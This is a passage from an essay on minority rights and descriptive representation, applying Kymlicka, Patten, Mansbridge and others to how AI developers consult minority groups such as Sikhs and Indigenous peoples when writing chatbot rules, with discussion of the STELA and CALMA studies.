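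Kymlicka agrees that cultures overlap and borrow from each other. But he argues that borrowed options mean something to people only when they become part of a shared social life, usually in a shared language, and that people can learn from other societies while still belonging to their own. Group rights are meant to let members continue their practices for as long as they wish, not to freeze them.

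This is a good answer to the claim that people can choose from loose cultural materials. It shows that people need some functioning society, but not that they need the one they were born into. To explain why it should be their own, Kymlicka says that people need secure belonging. Callan (2016), in *Kymlicka on Cultural Rights and Liberalism*, replies that many people who belong to a secure nation still feel they don't belong, and that others find belonging in religion, family or friendship.

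A chatbot resembles Waldron's picture of modern culture, since it can offer anyone a Bible story, a Roman myth and a Grimms' tale in the same conversation. But developers train language models mainly on dominant languages, so chatbots offer much less from small cultures and get more of it wrong. Someone who agreed with Waldron could still want minorities to help correct those mistakes.

Blurred borders cause a more practical problem for consent. If two neighbouring peoples tell the same sacred story and only one agrees to let a chatbot retell it, the developer needs a way to decide whose answer counts. The UN Declaration gives each people the right to determine its own membership, but that doesn't settle who owns a story two peoples share. A developer could reasonably wait until both agree, because withholding the story for a while does less lasting damage than publishing it.

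Callan offers a defence of self-government that depends less on culture. People may want to rule themselves for many reasons, and preserving their culture is only one. If a First Nation in Canada gained more power and its culture then became less distinctive, its claim to that power would hardly be weaker. Canada's history of colonising and misgoverning Indigenous peoples supports the claim without any theory about how people choose. On this defence, a chatbot could wrong a people even if it retold the sacred story perfectly, because they would have had no say in whether it should.

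### Nations, immigrants and Patten's repair

Kymlicka gives national minorities much stronger rights than immigrants, mainly because most immigrants chose to leave their own society, whereas national minorities often became part of a larger state by force. Callan objects that many members of national minorities could also leave if they did not want to assimilate, so choice can't explain the difference. Kymlicka treats refugees, who never chose freely, as a special problem.

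Kymlicka also points out that immigrants typically ask only for fair terms on which to join their new society. Callan accepts this but suspects that immigrants may have lowered their expectations in order to be accepted. AI developers should be careful about what they infer from modest requests. An immigrant organisation might ask only that an AI system answer politely about the kirpan because it doubts it could get an accurate answer.

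Some people fit neither category. Callan imagines a Latina student at Stanford who grew up in a rural community in California, where her family has lived for generations. She may find the university culturally foreign, but she is not an immigrant and may have no wish to belong to a separate nation. If she demands respect for her culture, Kymlicka's theory can't explain why anyone should listen. Kymlicka has agreed that *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989), the book in which the theory began, had the flaws its critics identified. But he defends its two projects, the foundations of liberalism and the practical theory of minority claims, as worthwhile if kept apart.

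The political philosopher Alan Patten tries to repair the theory in *Equal Recognition* (2014). In *Equal Citizenship, Neutrality, and Democracy*, he summarises the book's thesis as being that there are basic reasons of principle to give cultural minorities specific forms of recognition and accommodation. Patten thinks everyone should have a fair opportunity to live by their own values, so the state should not favour some people's values over others'. Where it must get involved, it should give different groups roughly equivalent support.

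Callan explains the idea with public sports facilities. A town that built only what the majority wanted would be unfair to everyone else, but it need not build an ice rink for a handful of skaters. Support should reflect both demand and cost. If the town could cheaply adapt an existing hall for a few enthusiasts of an unusual sport, it should. The same reasoning applies more strongly to language, religion and national feeling, because people experience neglect of these as disrespect for who they are.

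On this view, the strength of a claim depends on how closely it is tied to people's identity and how great a burden it would be to meet, not on whether it comes from immigrants or a national minority. The Latina student can therefore make a claim like anyone else. A people with a strong and widespread national identity has a good case for self-government, but a rich region has a poor case if it invokes a weak national identity to avoid sharing its taxes.

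Patten's rule of proportional support would suit AI developers quite well. Training a model to speak a language with 500 speakers may be expensive, and a developer could reasonably do less for it than for Punjabi. Explaining the kirpan accurately takes a few sentences, so a group's small size is hardly a reason to refuse. Burdens that might fall on other people, such as parents who worry about safety, are harder to deal with, and the rule gives no way to weigh them.

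Callan warns that Patten's principle may protect minorities less than it seems to, because other urgent claims can outweigh it. A school system that has to choose between bilingual classes and better teaching for disabled children may rightly choose the latter. A developer with a limited budget could make similar choices and pass over the same small groups each time. Patten answers that a state that overrides a group's claim owes it something later. For an AI developer, that would mean keeping a record of the requests it turned down and giving them priority when it trains the next model.

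Equal recognition is also mainly about what people receive, and a developer could in principle provide it without giving any group a seat. The developer would have to know which practices matter most to people's identity, and members of the group are usually the best source. That is a good reason to consult immigrant communities on rules about their practices. But consultation is not enough for the Indigenous people with the sacred story, who claim the right to decide whether the chatbot tells it.

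## When members of a group need to speak for it themselves

If a people claims authority over a sacred story, only its own representatives can give or refuse permission to use it. Most groups that want a say in an AI system make the weaker claim that it should treat them well, which an outsider might be able to arrange. A historian of Sikhism could write a good rule about the kirpan, perhaps a better one than a Sikh chosen at random. A developer therefore needs a way to tell when a well-informed outsider is enough.

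In 1999, Mansbridge asked when Black people and women need legislators from their own group, and answered with "a contingent yes". Descriptive representation has costs, she argued, and they are most worth paying in four situations:

- the group distrusts the people in power, who may pay it little attention
- the group's interests have not yet settled into definite positions
- society has treated the group as unfit to rule
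- the group's members do not see the institution as legitimate.

Distrust and unsettled interests make it hard for an outsider to serve the group well. The group's reputation for being unfit to govern and a lack of legitimacy are reasons to include its members even if an outsider would get the same laws passed.

### Counting votes and using judgement

Mansbridge uses left-handed people to explain why the answer depends on the task. A right-handed legislator can vote for left-handers' interests perfectly well if left-handers would punish a wrong vote at the next election. But a left-handed legislator is better placed to discuss the design of surgical instruments, because nobody can predict which questions will come up and someone who is left-handed can respond from experience.

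Value elicitation involves both kinds of task. A developer's staff can add up Sikh participants' votes correctly even if none of them is Sikh. Choosing the prompts and turning comments into rules are more like the discussion about surgical instruments. Staff don't face election, and a small group's business hardly affects the company's revenue, so they have little reason to get these tasks right for that group.

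In *Democracy and the Representation of Difference and The Politics of Presence*, the political theorist Anne Phillips (2000) contrasts a "politics of ideas", in which every opinion gets its fair share of seats, with a "politics of presence", in which members of excluded groups also hold some seats. She argues that if representatives only carried out a programme voters had already approved, it would hardly matter who they were. But most voters also want them to use their own judgement, which draws on experience. By this reasoning, a developer should worry more about who chooses the questions and writes up the results than about who counts the answers, because those tasks take more judgement.

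Phillips thinks a well-informed agricultural expert could represent farmers' interests, but doubts that a male expert on gender could represent women's perspectives. One reason is that a perspective belongs to people in a particular position. Her other reason is that, after a long period of exclusion, making policy without the people concerned is paternalistic and will almost certainly produce skewed results. The charge of paternalism applies even to a good rule. A developer could check whether the results are skewed by asking an outside expert and a Sikh panel to draft the same rule separately, then comparing the drafts.

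In the interview *The politics of presence revisited* (2023), Phillips says that presence and ideas are not exclusive alternatives, and that elected representatives still have a duty to the party programme on which they stood. Britain's 1997 election shows how presence and that duty can conflict. The share of women in parliament doubled to just over 18%, largely because Labour had taken steps to select more women. But when the new Labour government ended special benefits for single parents, those women had no clear mandate to oppose it.

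### Distrust

In 1970, American women's groups were campaigning to add an Equal Rights Amendment to the Constitution. Senator Birch Bayh, an ally, suggested wording based on an existing amendment about racial equality. The campaigners rejected it as too weak. They distrusted Bayh, and a young man on his staff had reportedly called them "hysterical".

Mansbridge thinks Bayh's wording would have removed an uncertainty that later helped defeat the amendment, and that the campaigners might have accepted it from a powerful woman senator. There was no such senator, so nobody can know whether they would have. But the case shows how distrust can lead a group to reject a reasonable proposal from an ally.

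Having members speak for the group matters more for some groups than for others. Mansbridge cites a study by Claudine Gay which found that African Americans were more likely to contact their legislator if the legislator was also African American. Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study with women and found no such difference. Mansbridge concludes that the case for descriptive representation is stronger when the gap in communication between the dominant group and the other group is wider.

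To test whether members of a group tell the company less than they tell each other, an elicitation team could randomly assign Sikh participants to an interviewer from a Sikh organisation or one from the company. If the Sikh organisation's interviewers heard many more stories about complaints over kirpans, the company's interviews would be missing some of them. If both heard much the same answers, distrust would not be a strong reason to bring in representatives.

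### Interests that have not yet taken shape

Mansbridge calls interests "uncrystallized" when an issue is so new that parties and candidates have no settled position on it. In 1993, the US Senate was about to renew the United Daughters of the Confederacy's patent on a design that included the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black senator, objected and persuaded enough of the others to change their votes to block the renewal. She had probably never mentioned the subject in her campaign, so a white senator who had carefully studied what Black voters were asking for would have found nothing about it.

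Many questions about chatbots are at this stage, so this may be the condition that AI developers meet most often. Few religious organisations have a position on what a chatbot should tell a parent who is worried about a kirpan. A team could first check whether it can learn a group's view from what the group has published. If not, it could test whether members change their minds after talking to each other. STELA, Google DeepMind's study of four American groups, collected the right data for this, because participants rated each chatbot conversation on a seven-point scale before and after discussing it. A survey would have been enough if the ratings barely changed, but it would have recorded only first reactions if they changed a lot.

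Discussion within the group can also separate what people demand from what they need. Mansbridge (2023), in *“A Contingent ‘Yes’” Revisited*, argues that good negotiators look for the interest behind each side's stated position, which they may be able to satisfy with less sacrifice from the other side. Sikh delegates might demand that a chatbot never advise anyone to report a kirpan. If their underlying interest is that schools speak to the family before treating a child as a threat, they could accept a rule requiring this, and worried parents might accept it too. An outsider who knew only the demand would know less about what to offer.

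Mansbridge adds that marginalised people often need a forum of their own to work out such interests. Black women in the US Congress could already join the Black caucus and the women's caucus, but they also formed a caucus on Black maternal health.

### Fitness to rule and legitimacy

If the law once barred a group from voting, having few of that group's members in the legislature can reinforce the idea that they are unfit to govern. Mansbridge compares this with women's sport. Americans used to think of women as unathletic, and the growth of women's sport changed how they saw even women who never played. She mainly wants to change how dominant groups see excluded groups, and considers this a benefit whether or not the laws improve. The drawback is that a group claiming seats because of past exclusion publicly presents itself as disadvantaged.

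This argument is weaker for AI, because few people know who advises a developer. STELA's participants were anonymous, so they could not change anyone's idea of who is fit to make decisions about technology. A standing panel with named members might change that idea, though much less than a parliament would. A team could ask whether the public sees members of the group making decisions or only hears about them as victims of bad answers.

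On legitimacy, Mansbridge argues that people accept a policy more readily if they had a voice in it through a representative, even when their side lost. A developer could test this by showing a disputed rule to members of a group, such as Sikhs, and telling a random half of them, truthfully, that other members had helped to write it. But in 2023, Mansbridge accepted Katherine Tate's point that Black Americans feel better represented by Black politicians but do not trust the wider political system more as a result. Sikhs might likewise approve of the rule and still distrust the company.

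### What minority citizens want from representatives

Theorists can misjudge what members of minorities care about. *Minoritized citizens' perspectives on political representation* (De Jong, 2025) reports on 29 focus groups with 143 people from ethnic and racial minorities in France, Germany and the Netherlands. Most participants cared above all about whether politicians advanced their interests. They valued politicians who shared their experience because they could better imagine the participants' lives and concerns. Some politicians from the majority had learned to do this through empathy and close contact with minority communities, but participants thought most had not.

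Participants also doubted that minority politicians could achieve much in institutions that the majority dominates. De Jong concludes that electing more of them is necessary but not sufficient. This fits Mansbridge's view that substantive representation is the main goal and shared experience is valuable mostly as a means to it.

Focus group participants, especially Muslims, also objected to politicians who talked about their group as criminals, terrorists or people who abuse the welfare system. De Jong calls this misrepresentation and distinguishes it from being ignored. A seat in parliament would not necessarily fix it. A chatbot that answers other people's questions about a minority can misrepresent that minority in the same way.

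### Choosing groups and numbers

Mansbridge suggests three questions for deciding which groups are good candidates for descriptive representation. What in the existing process has reduced the group's numbers? Do its members consider themselves able to represent themselves? Has a dominant group ever deliberately made it difficult or illegal for them to do so? A developer could answer the first from its own recruitment records. Answering the third would usually require looking at the history of the wider society, since AI developers are too new to have excluded many groups on purpose.

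Mansbridge gives several reasons why one member of a group is rarely enough, even though in theory a discussion needs only one person who knows the relevant facts. People from the same group can develop ideas together that none would have had alone. A lone member may be reluctant to say something unpopular, and the others may dismiss it as a personal opinion. Much of the work happens in subcommittees, and one person can't sit on all of them. Above all, as Young also argued, one person cannot show the range of views within a group.

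Illinois's Commission on the Status of Women had one Black woman among its 16 members when it debated a bill on sexual assault. The bill required a man accused of rape to show that the woman had consented, instead of requiring her to show that she had not. Black women had particular reasons to be torn about this, including the history of lynching and police racism. Mansbridge says it is unclear how deeply the commission discussed those concerns, if at all.

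Critics object that choosing representatives by group produces less able ones. Mansbridge replies that it hardly lowers ability if the group is absent for reasons unrelated to ability. In AI, a group could be absent partly because its members lack technical knowledge. *Empowering Community-Driven Determination of Values for Language Models* (Raman, 2024) argues that people who are unfamiliar with AI contribute less when developers consult them. This is a better reason to train participants than to leave them out, because the developer's own experts can supply technical knowledge more easily than they can supply experience of being in the minority.

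Mansbridge thinks the greatest drawback of having members speak for their own group is that it suggests all members are essentially alike. She therefore preferred easily changed arrangements to permanent quotas, although by 2023 she had become more favourable to some legal quotas for women outside the United States. She also accepted that her four conditions are "close to irrelevant" where a treaty gives an Indigenous people the right to its own representatives. Under such a treaty, the people with the sacred story do not have to prove that they distrust the developer before they can speak for themselves.

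### How STELA gathered its rules

STELA is the most detailed attempt so far to find out what marginalised groups would put in a chatbot's rules. Google DeepMind held the sessions between December 2022 and March 2023, and Bergman and colleagues published the results in 2024. They wanted to know how rules based on these groups' views would differ from the ones developers wrote.

The experts who suggested themes, four for each group, included journalists, academics and civil rights lawyers. One theme was language that implies Latino people are in the country illegally. The researchers had Chinchilla, an early language model, write both sides of a conversation on each theme. From hundreds of these conversations, they chose six to ten for each session. They looked for borderline cases, because obviously harmless ones would not start a discussion and very toxic ones might upset people needlessly.

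Each of the eight focus groups had four to six people and met online for 90 minutes. Before meeting, participants rated the conversations and explained their ratings. They then discussed the conversations with a professional moderator and rated them again.

The discussions produced some of the knowledge we would expect from the argument for descriptive representation. In one conversation, the chatbot explained that African Americans are underrepresented in technology because of the "digital divide", or unequal access to computers and the internet. A participant called this partly correct, but pointed out that states do not give Black schools the same services. In another, the chatbot told someone from rural Southeast Asia that five years of work experience ruled out a scholarship. A participant worried that this could discourage people from pursuing higher education when cost was already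 an obstacle.

Much of this detail disappeared when the researchers drafted rules from the comments. When a participant said that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", for example, the researchers wrote a rule against being rude or judgemental towards the user. Three groups made similar comments about chatbots that assume things about users, and the researchers merged these into one rule. They kept the participants' reasons so that the experts who checked the wording could see them.

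### How the rules differed from developers' rules

Bergman and colleagues compared their 38 STELA rules with three published sets: 57 rules for Anthropic's Claude, 23 for DeepMind's research chatbot Sparrow, and 11 for Meta's Llama 2. They labelled each rule with one or more of ten categories, giving the STELA rules 47 labels in total. The percentages below are shares of labels, not of rules.

| | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
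|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpfulness | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humility | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Factual accuracy | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Avoiding harm | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Honesty about itself | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Deference to humanity | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

Participants mostly wanted a chatbot that was fair, gave sources and admitted uncertainty, and they did not ask it to confirm their beliefs. Several said it should never sacrifice truth for politeness. This is some reassurance for anyone who expects minorities to use their own forum to demand flattering answers.

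The gap on impartiality is large, but it depends partly on how the researchers defined the categories. One STELA rule under impartiality forbids prejudice against people because of their race, culture or religion. The Claude rules include a right to equal treatment and freedom from discrimination, which the researchers counted under human rights. Combining the two categories leaves STELA's share at 21.3%, but raises Claude's from 0 to 11% and Llama 2's to 13.3%.

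The choice of conversations probably explains much of the gap on avoiding harm. Every theme concerned speech about the participants' own group, and the researchers had removed the most toxic material, so participants had little reason to propose rules about weapons or self-harm, which the Llama 2 list covers. But people who spend 90 minutes discussing slanted answers about their own group are likely to ask for impartial ones.

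The same caution applies to what participants did not raise. No STELA rule dealt with human rights, including privacy, or with keeping AI obedient to people, and nobody raised the risk that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Participants may well have cared about these topics, but nobody had shown them a conversation about any of these, and the moderator asked them for missing themes based on their own experience.

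### Differences between the four groups

All four groups wanted the chatbot to give accurate answers with reliable sources, avoid stereotypes, and not give its own opinions. They differed in what else they emphasised. Helpfulness accounted for 27% of the labels for the Southeast Asian groups' rules but 10% of those for the women's rules. The women put the most emphasis on consideration, and wanted an answer about the wage gap to mention women who cannot have children or choose not to. None of the Latino groups' rules were labelled as consideration.

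These percentages come from very few rules. The women's and the Latino groups' rules received only 21 labels each, so one extra rule would have moved a figure by nearly five percentage points. The groups also discussed different conversations, so the results can't show whether Southeast Asian participants valued helpfulness more than women did or had seen less helpful answers.

A few rules were specific to one group, and these are better evidence that membership matters. African American participants did not want the chatbot to infer anyone's race from skin colour. Latino participants did not want it to call undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens", but the experts had suggested language about illegality as a theme before any Latino participant spoke. Those participants may have improved the rule, but the study doesn't show that they raised a subject the experts would have missed.

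### What STELA's design cannot show

A comparison with developers' rules can't isolate the effect of belonging to a minority, because the participants, unlike the developers, were also ordinary members of the public. The researchers would have needed similar sessions with white men to separate the two effects.

The principles that a broad sample of Americans chose for *Collective Constitutional AI* offer a rough substitute. Caputo reports that they stressed objectivity and impartiality, and tended to encourage good behaviour more than forbid bad behaviour. STELA's rules differed from the developers' in much the same ways, so its main result may show a difference between the public and AI companies. If so, a developer could have learned from a general survey that people want impartial answers, and should use separate forums to find the more specific rules.

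Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that their process was neither fully deliberative nor fully participatory, since participants did not have to reach agreement and did not propose the rules. This matters a great deal on Phillips's argument, because members of each group were present for the discussion, but the researchers chose the conversations and drafted the rules, the two tasks that required the most discretion.

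No one trained a model on the rules either. Bergman and colleagues leave open whether community rules would reduce harm more than developers' rules do. They also had a second set of reviewers check the rules against legal standards and human rights, and the reviewers found tensions with what participants wanted. The published rules do not include those reviewers' changes. A company that wanted to use the rules would have to decide whether to overrule the participants, and on whose advice.

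### Letting participants choose the subject

*CALMA* (2025) was partly a response to STELA's reliance on conversations that researchers had chosen. Participants learned a method for describing a chatbot's behaviour, held their own conversations with it, labelled the values they saw in its answers, and then met to agree on which qualities mattered most. The researchers taught the method with examples from an unrelated subject to avoid suggesting answers to the participants.

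In one study, 11 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and 15 professionals from India put questions to a chatbot that helped high school students with history. The MIT group asked about subjects such as the American South and the assassination of Malcolm X. The Indian group asked about colonial rule and Kashmir. A researcher in either country might have thought of some of these subjects, but probably not all.

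Both groups complained of "bias" but meant different things by it. The Indian participants were mainly concerned with religious and colonial bias, and the MIT students with slavery, race and the treatment of Native Americans. A survey that asked both groups whether a chatbot should be unbiased would have found complete agreement and missed this difference. STELA's popular rules on impartiality may hide similar differences.

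In the final discussions, the MIT students asked for answers that distinguish minority from majority perspectives on historical events. The Indian group wanted the views of both colonisers and colonised. *CALMA* also shows the drawbacks of an open process. Early on, participants produced labels unrelated to values, such as "summary" and "introduction", until the researchers improved the training. The Indian group had 12 people in its online discussion and ran short of time, and some members doubted they had reached a real consensus.

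The pilot is weak evidence about minorities, because the researchers did not select either group as a minority or try to make it representative. Men outnumbered women in both groups. The researchers did not train a model on the results. They warn that open discussion can reproduce inequalities within a group, and suggest smaller sessions for people whom others might talk over.

### Newer community studies

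Some later work has built a community's explanations into a working system. In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) worked with 22 members of Bangladesh's Hindu and Chakma communities, the country's largest religious and Indigenous ethnic minorities. They collected 132 examples of insensitive speech in Bengali. The remarks dismissed or misdescribed a minority's practices without openly attacking anyone, so most moderators would not class them as hate speech. Members explained why each remark hurt, drawing on religious texts, oral history and their own lives.

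When someone submits a new remark, the system finds the most relevant of these explanations and gives them to GPT-4, which writes feedback for moderators. Because the researchers did not condense the explanations into general rules, more of the community's reasoning reaches the model than in STELA, where "mean" became a rule about rudeness. The same approach could give a chatbot a Sikh family's account of the kirpan when a parent asks about one.

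Unlike STELA, Das and colleagues also included people from the majority in their evaluation. They found that the added explanations made GPT-4's feedback more accurate in context, and that opinions of the feedback's usefulness differed by ethnicity but not by religion. Only 15 people took part in that test, so it could easily have missed a difference by religion.

Other proposals would give communities control over more of the process. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) recommends that communities write the guidelines for labelling data, define what counts as a correct response, and keep the right to withdraw their recordings. It also points out that a community may want some of its speech to go unrecognised, because of cultural rules or fear of surveillance. An outside team trying to make speech recognition work equally well for everyone could easily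 overlook that wish.

If a group's interests are still forming, one consultation may not be enough. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that citizens help draft, test and revise a national model's constitution in repeated rounds. A group could then respond to the model's actual answers, which is easier than predicting them. But the proposal is about citizens in general, and repetition would not help a minority that is outvoted in every round. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) held four workshops of about three hours on AI research assistants and grouped participants by academic discipline. Such work can improve methods of participation without showing what any minority wants.

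Developers may try to learn a community's norms from its behaviour online instead of meeting its members. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) does this by modelling the kinds of posts a community accepts. It warns that the data omits people who stay silent or have left, so the method may learn the values of whoever holds power in the community. For sensitive communities, such as mental health forums, it recommends consulting people first.

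A language model could also try to predict what members of a group would say. *CommunityBench* (2026) tested 17 models on tasks involving 6,919 communities and found that their ability to capture each community's preferences was limited. Newer models may do better, and accurate predictions would be useful where a group already has a settled view. Predictions would be less reliable on questions that the group's members have yet to discuss. They also would not reduce distrust, since people who doubt that a company will listen to them have no more reason to trust its model to speak for them.

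## Who may speak for a group

A Sikh who joins a developer's focus group gives evidence about what Sikhs think, but other Sikhs did not choose that person. This hardly matters until the developer wants the group's agreement, for example to a rule that schools should speak to a child's family first. The participant can call the rule a reasonable compromise but can't accept it for anyone else.

### Authorisation and accountability

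According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitkin's formal side of representation has two parts. Authorisation is the way a representative gets the position, such as winning an election. Accountability is the power of the people represented to punish a representative who ignores their wishes. Neither makes a representative good at the job. A delegate elected by Sikhs may never read the draft rules, while a volunteer may work on them for weeks. But Sikhs had a chance to choose someone other than the elected delegate, and they can do so next time if the delegate accepts a bad compromise.

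The political scientist Andrew Rehfeld has a looser account, in which someone is a representative if the relevant audience accepts them as one. The encyclopedia notes that this allows undemocratic representation. Rehfeld's account also fits many AI consultations uncomfortably well, because the audience is the developer. A person becomes "the Sikh representative" when the company starts treating them as one, whatever other Sikhs think.

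A developer that wants more than evidence could choose members of the group by lottery, go to an organisation the group runs, or deal with a body the group elects.

| | Who chooses the representatives | Who can remove them | Who is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment by the developer | The developer | The developer | People the recruiters don't reach |
| Lottery within the group | Chance, using a list that somebody drew up | Usually nobody | People not on the list, and small subgroups |
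| The group's own organisation | Its leaders or members | Its leaders or members | People who don't join |
| An elected body | Voters | Voters | People who can't vote or whose side lost |

Choosing representatives by lottery requires a list of members, and most religions have no public one. So someone has to decide, for example, whether a person who never goes to a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, counts as a Sikh. A small panel chosen by lottery can also miss a subgroup by chance. Wielinga and Buijsman observe that people may accept elected representatives more readily, but that representatives chosen by lottery may more closely resemble the people they represent. They do not say whether acceptance or resemblance matters more.

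An organisation can reach a considered position and answer to its members for it. But some political scientists have found that interest groups can fail their worst-off members, and the developer still decides which organisation to consult. An elected body, such as the Sámi Parliament in Norway, has a much clearer mandate, but most religious and racial minorities have no such body.

A developer could combine these methods by negotiating with an organisation or elected body and using a random sample of the group as a check. Suppose a Sikh organisation proposes a rule about the kirpan and only 30% of the sampled Sikhs support it. The organisation may have thought harder about the problem than the people sampled, or it may have lost touch with them. The developer should find out which before it tells anyone that Sikhs agreed.

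### Following instructions or using judgement

Representatives also need to know how far they may depart from what their group told them. Political theorists distinguish delegates, who follow the expressed wishes of the people they represent, from trustees, who do what they think is best. The eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role, arguing that a member of parliament serves the whole nation, not just the town that elected them.

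Pitkin thought that representatives should be free to use their judgement but owe an explanation when they go against people's wishes. This suits decisions about AI well, because a Sikh delegate will face questions that no Sikh meeting has discussed. If the developer asks what a chatbot should say about kirpans on aeroplanes, for example, the delegate has to answer and then explain the answer to other Sikhs.

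A company may ask panellists to keep draft rules secret until it releases the model. They then can't consult anyone before making their choices, or defend those choices while the rules can still change. Young described democratic representation as a continuing process in which people authorise a representative, see what that person does, and then judge it. A panel that meets in secret and then dissolves leaves out most of that process. If a developer can't share its drafts, it could at least publish what the group's representatives asked for and how the developer replied.

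Unelected spokespeople can face a weaker form of accountability. The political theorist Michael Saward treats representation as a claim made to an audience, and wants the people it concerns to have the final say on whether it is true. A developer could publish the names of organisations claiming to speak for Sikhs and invite Sikhs to object. Most Sikhs would never see the notice, so silence would not prove consent, but the developer would find it hard to ignore many objections.

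### Which members to choose

Even if everyone agrees that a Sikh should represent Sikhs, somebody has to decide which Sikh. The political theorist Suzanne Dovi addresses this problem in *Preferable descriptive representatives* (2002). Earlier theorists had argued for more representatives from disadvantaged groups without saying how to choose among the candidates, and some thought that nobody could or should say. Dovi argues that the better candidates are those who have strong mutual relationships with the dispossessed subgroups of their own group.

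A Sikh lawyer who advises large companies and a Sikh who runs a helpline for newly arrived families may both have worn a kirpan to school. But the helpline worker is more likely to hear from a mother who speaks only Punjabi and whose son's school has just called the police. A representative has to care about such families, and the families have to regard that person as someone who speaks for them, so the lawyer's concern alone isn't enough. For evidence of this, a developer could ask poorer members of the group whom they would turn to for help.

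However, a developer that applies this test itself has to judge who is dispossessed within a community it may barely know. Elected leaders it passes over could reasonably question a company's right to do so. Dovi's criterion is therefore safer as advice to the people entitled to choose, such as a group's voters or an organisation's members. A developer that recruits participants directly still needs some criterion, and this one is better than choosing people because they speak fluent English or have free time.

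### Disagreement within a group

Mansbridge's greatest worry about having members speak for their own group was essentialism, the suggestion that they are all alike. *Descriptive Presentation* notes that this can lead people to conclude wrongly that any woman can represent all women. The paper adds that the usual approach to descriptive representation poorly captures less visible characteristics and the identities of people who belong to several groups.

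Young gives the example of a Latino representative who unintentionally represents straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. If 5% of a group's members are gay, a panel of twelve drawn at random from the group will have no gay members about 54% of the time. Adding seats would help, but no panel can reserve one for every combination of sex, age, sexuality, class and belief. Young concludes that people should not expect a representative to be identical to those they represent, because one person always has to speak for many who differ. A developer can still ask each representative whom they have consulted and who in the group would disagree with them.

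Fraser, in *Rethinking Recognition*, argues that politics built around a group's identity can make disagreement within the group harder to see. Once a group has to display a single authentic culture, its members face pressure to conform, and others may call critics disloyal. This hides the struggle over who has the power to represent the group, and so helps those already winning it. A developer that asks for "the Sikh view" could have this effect without meaning to favour anyone.

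### A faith divided over women's roles

Imagine a small religious minority in which most congregations allow only men to lead worship. Its elected, all-male council asks a developer to have its chatbot say that women cannot lead worship in this faith. A women's association replies that some congregations already let women do so, and wants the chatbot to say that members disagree about this. The developer surveys 100 men and 100 women from the faith. Of these, 75 men and 45 women support the council.

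The council wins by 120 to 80, although most of the women are against it. Voting within the group repeats, on a smaller scale, what minorities complain about in society at large. But the association can't claim to speak for all the women either, because nearly half of them agree with the council.

The developer can answer a curious outsider without deciding which side is right. The chatbot can say that most congregations reserve the role for men, that some do not, and that members disagree about whether this should change. The council may object that this presents a settled question as an open one, but telling people that there is no disagreement would be worse. To prepare this answer, the developer needs to hear from both sides but does not need to know exactly how many people each represents.

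The case is harder when a woman in the faith asks the chatbot how to persuade her congregation to let her lead worship. The council wants the chatbot to tell her to accept the rule. Describing the faith accurately won't settle whether the chatbot should help her.

### Members whose views outsiders reward

Women who disagree with the council are an internal minority, because the group's official spokespeople do not put forward their views. Political theorists sometimes use the term "dissident minorities" for internal minorities who dissent on a matter that most of the group considers vital to its survival or equal standing. An example would be a prominent member who supports a government's proposal to ban the faith's traditional dress in schools when nearly all other members oppose it.

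When members of a minority criticise their own group, other members may call them traitors, while outsiders may give them far more attention than their numbers would explain. The legal scholar Derrick Bell observed that white Americans often dismissed what Black people said about race, but granted "enhanced standing" to Black people who criticised other Black people. Outsiders often can't tell whether an opinion is typical of the group or rare, and they tend to believe a member who agrees with them.

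An institution can exploit disagreement within a group by choosing who represents it. In 1942, the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing was considering whether to end segregated seating in its cafeteria. Most of its Black employees wanted to end it, but some older ones did not, and managers deliberately chose these older workers to represent the rest. At the meetings, the older workers reported what most Black employees wanted rather than what they themselves preferred. The bureau eventually ended the segregation.

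An AI developer could easily do the same thing by accident. If its staff dislike the faith's dress, they will see the member who supports the ban as thoughtful and independent, and may invite that person back. Almost any group contains somebody who agrees with almost any proposal, so the developer learns very little from finding one member who approves of a rule. In Young's terms, the staff would have picked someone who shares the group's perspective but holds the staff's opinion.

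Excluding dissidents would be wrong, because a group's majority can be mistaken about its own interests. In the 1970s, Bell faced a backlash for an essay criticising the desegregation strategy of the NAACP, the leading Black civil rights organisation in the United States, but the essay later became a founding text of critical race theory. A fair rule is that dissidents may argue for their views as freely as anyone else, but neither they nor the developer may treat hearing from them as a substitute for hearing from the rest of the group. A developer could apply this rule by publishing how it chose its panel and how common each panellist's position is among a random sample of the group's members.

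### Accuracy and equal standing

If a group's members disagree about the group, a developer may struggle to define an accurate portrayal of it. Severin Engelmann and Daniel Susser argue in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* that accuracy is the wrong final goal. The usual method is to collect data on a group's values, train a model to reproduce them, and measure how closely it does so. Engelmann and Susser accept that an inaccurate portrayal can be a useful warning sign, but they think this method fails for three reasons.

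Accurate portrayals can keep a group in a lower position. The researcher Safiya Noble found that image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women. The results roughly matched the American workforce at the time, but they also reinforced the idea that these were the proper jobs for each sex. The other two problems are that somebody needs the authority to decide which portrayal is accurate, and that groups have no fixed membership or agreed self-image for a model to match. Averaging members' answers doesn't solve this, because the average is only one contestable account of the group. In the divided faith, a model that matched the survey would be 60% in favour of the council, a position no actual member holds.

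Engelmann and Susser would replace accuracy with Fraser's test of "parity of participation", under which a just society lets all its adult members deal with each other as peers. For that, everyone needs enough material resources, and institutions must not treat some kinds of people as worth less than others. The second condition can fail when a group's differences are ignored or when they are overemphasized. A chatbot that called every kirpan a knife would ignore what is distinctive about Sikhs, but it would also burden them by overemphasizing their difference if it brought up the kirpan whenever somebody mentioned a Sikh accountant.

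To pass the test, a minority has to show that the way others treat it denies its members equal standing, and that what it asks for would not lower anyone else's standing, inside the group or outside it. In Engelmann and Susser's example, a religious minority that seeks recognition for practices that undermine women's equality would fail the test.

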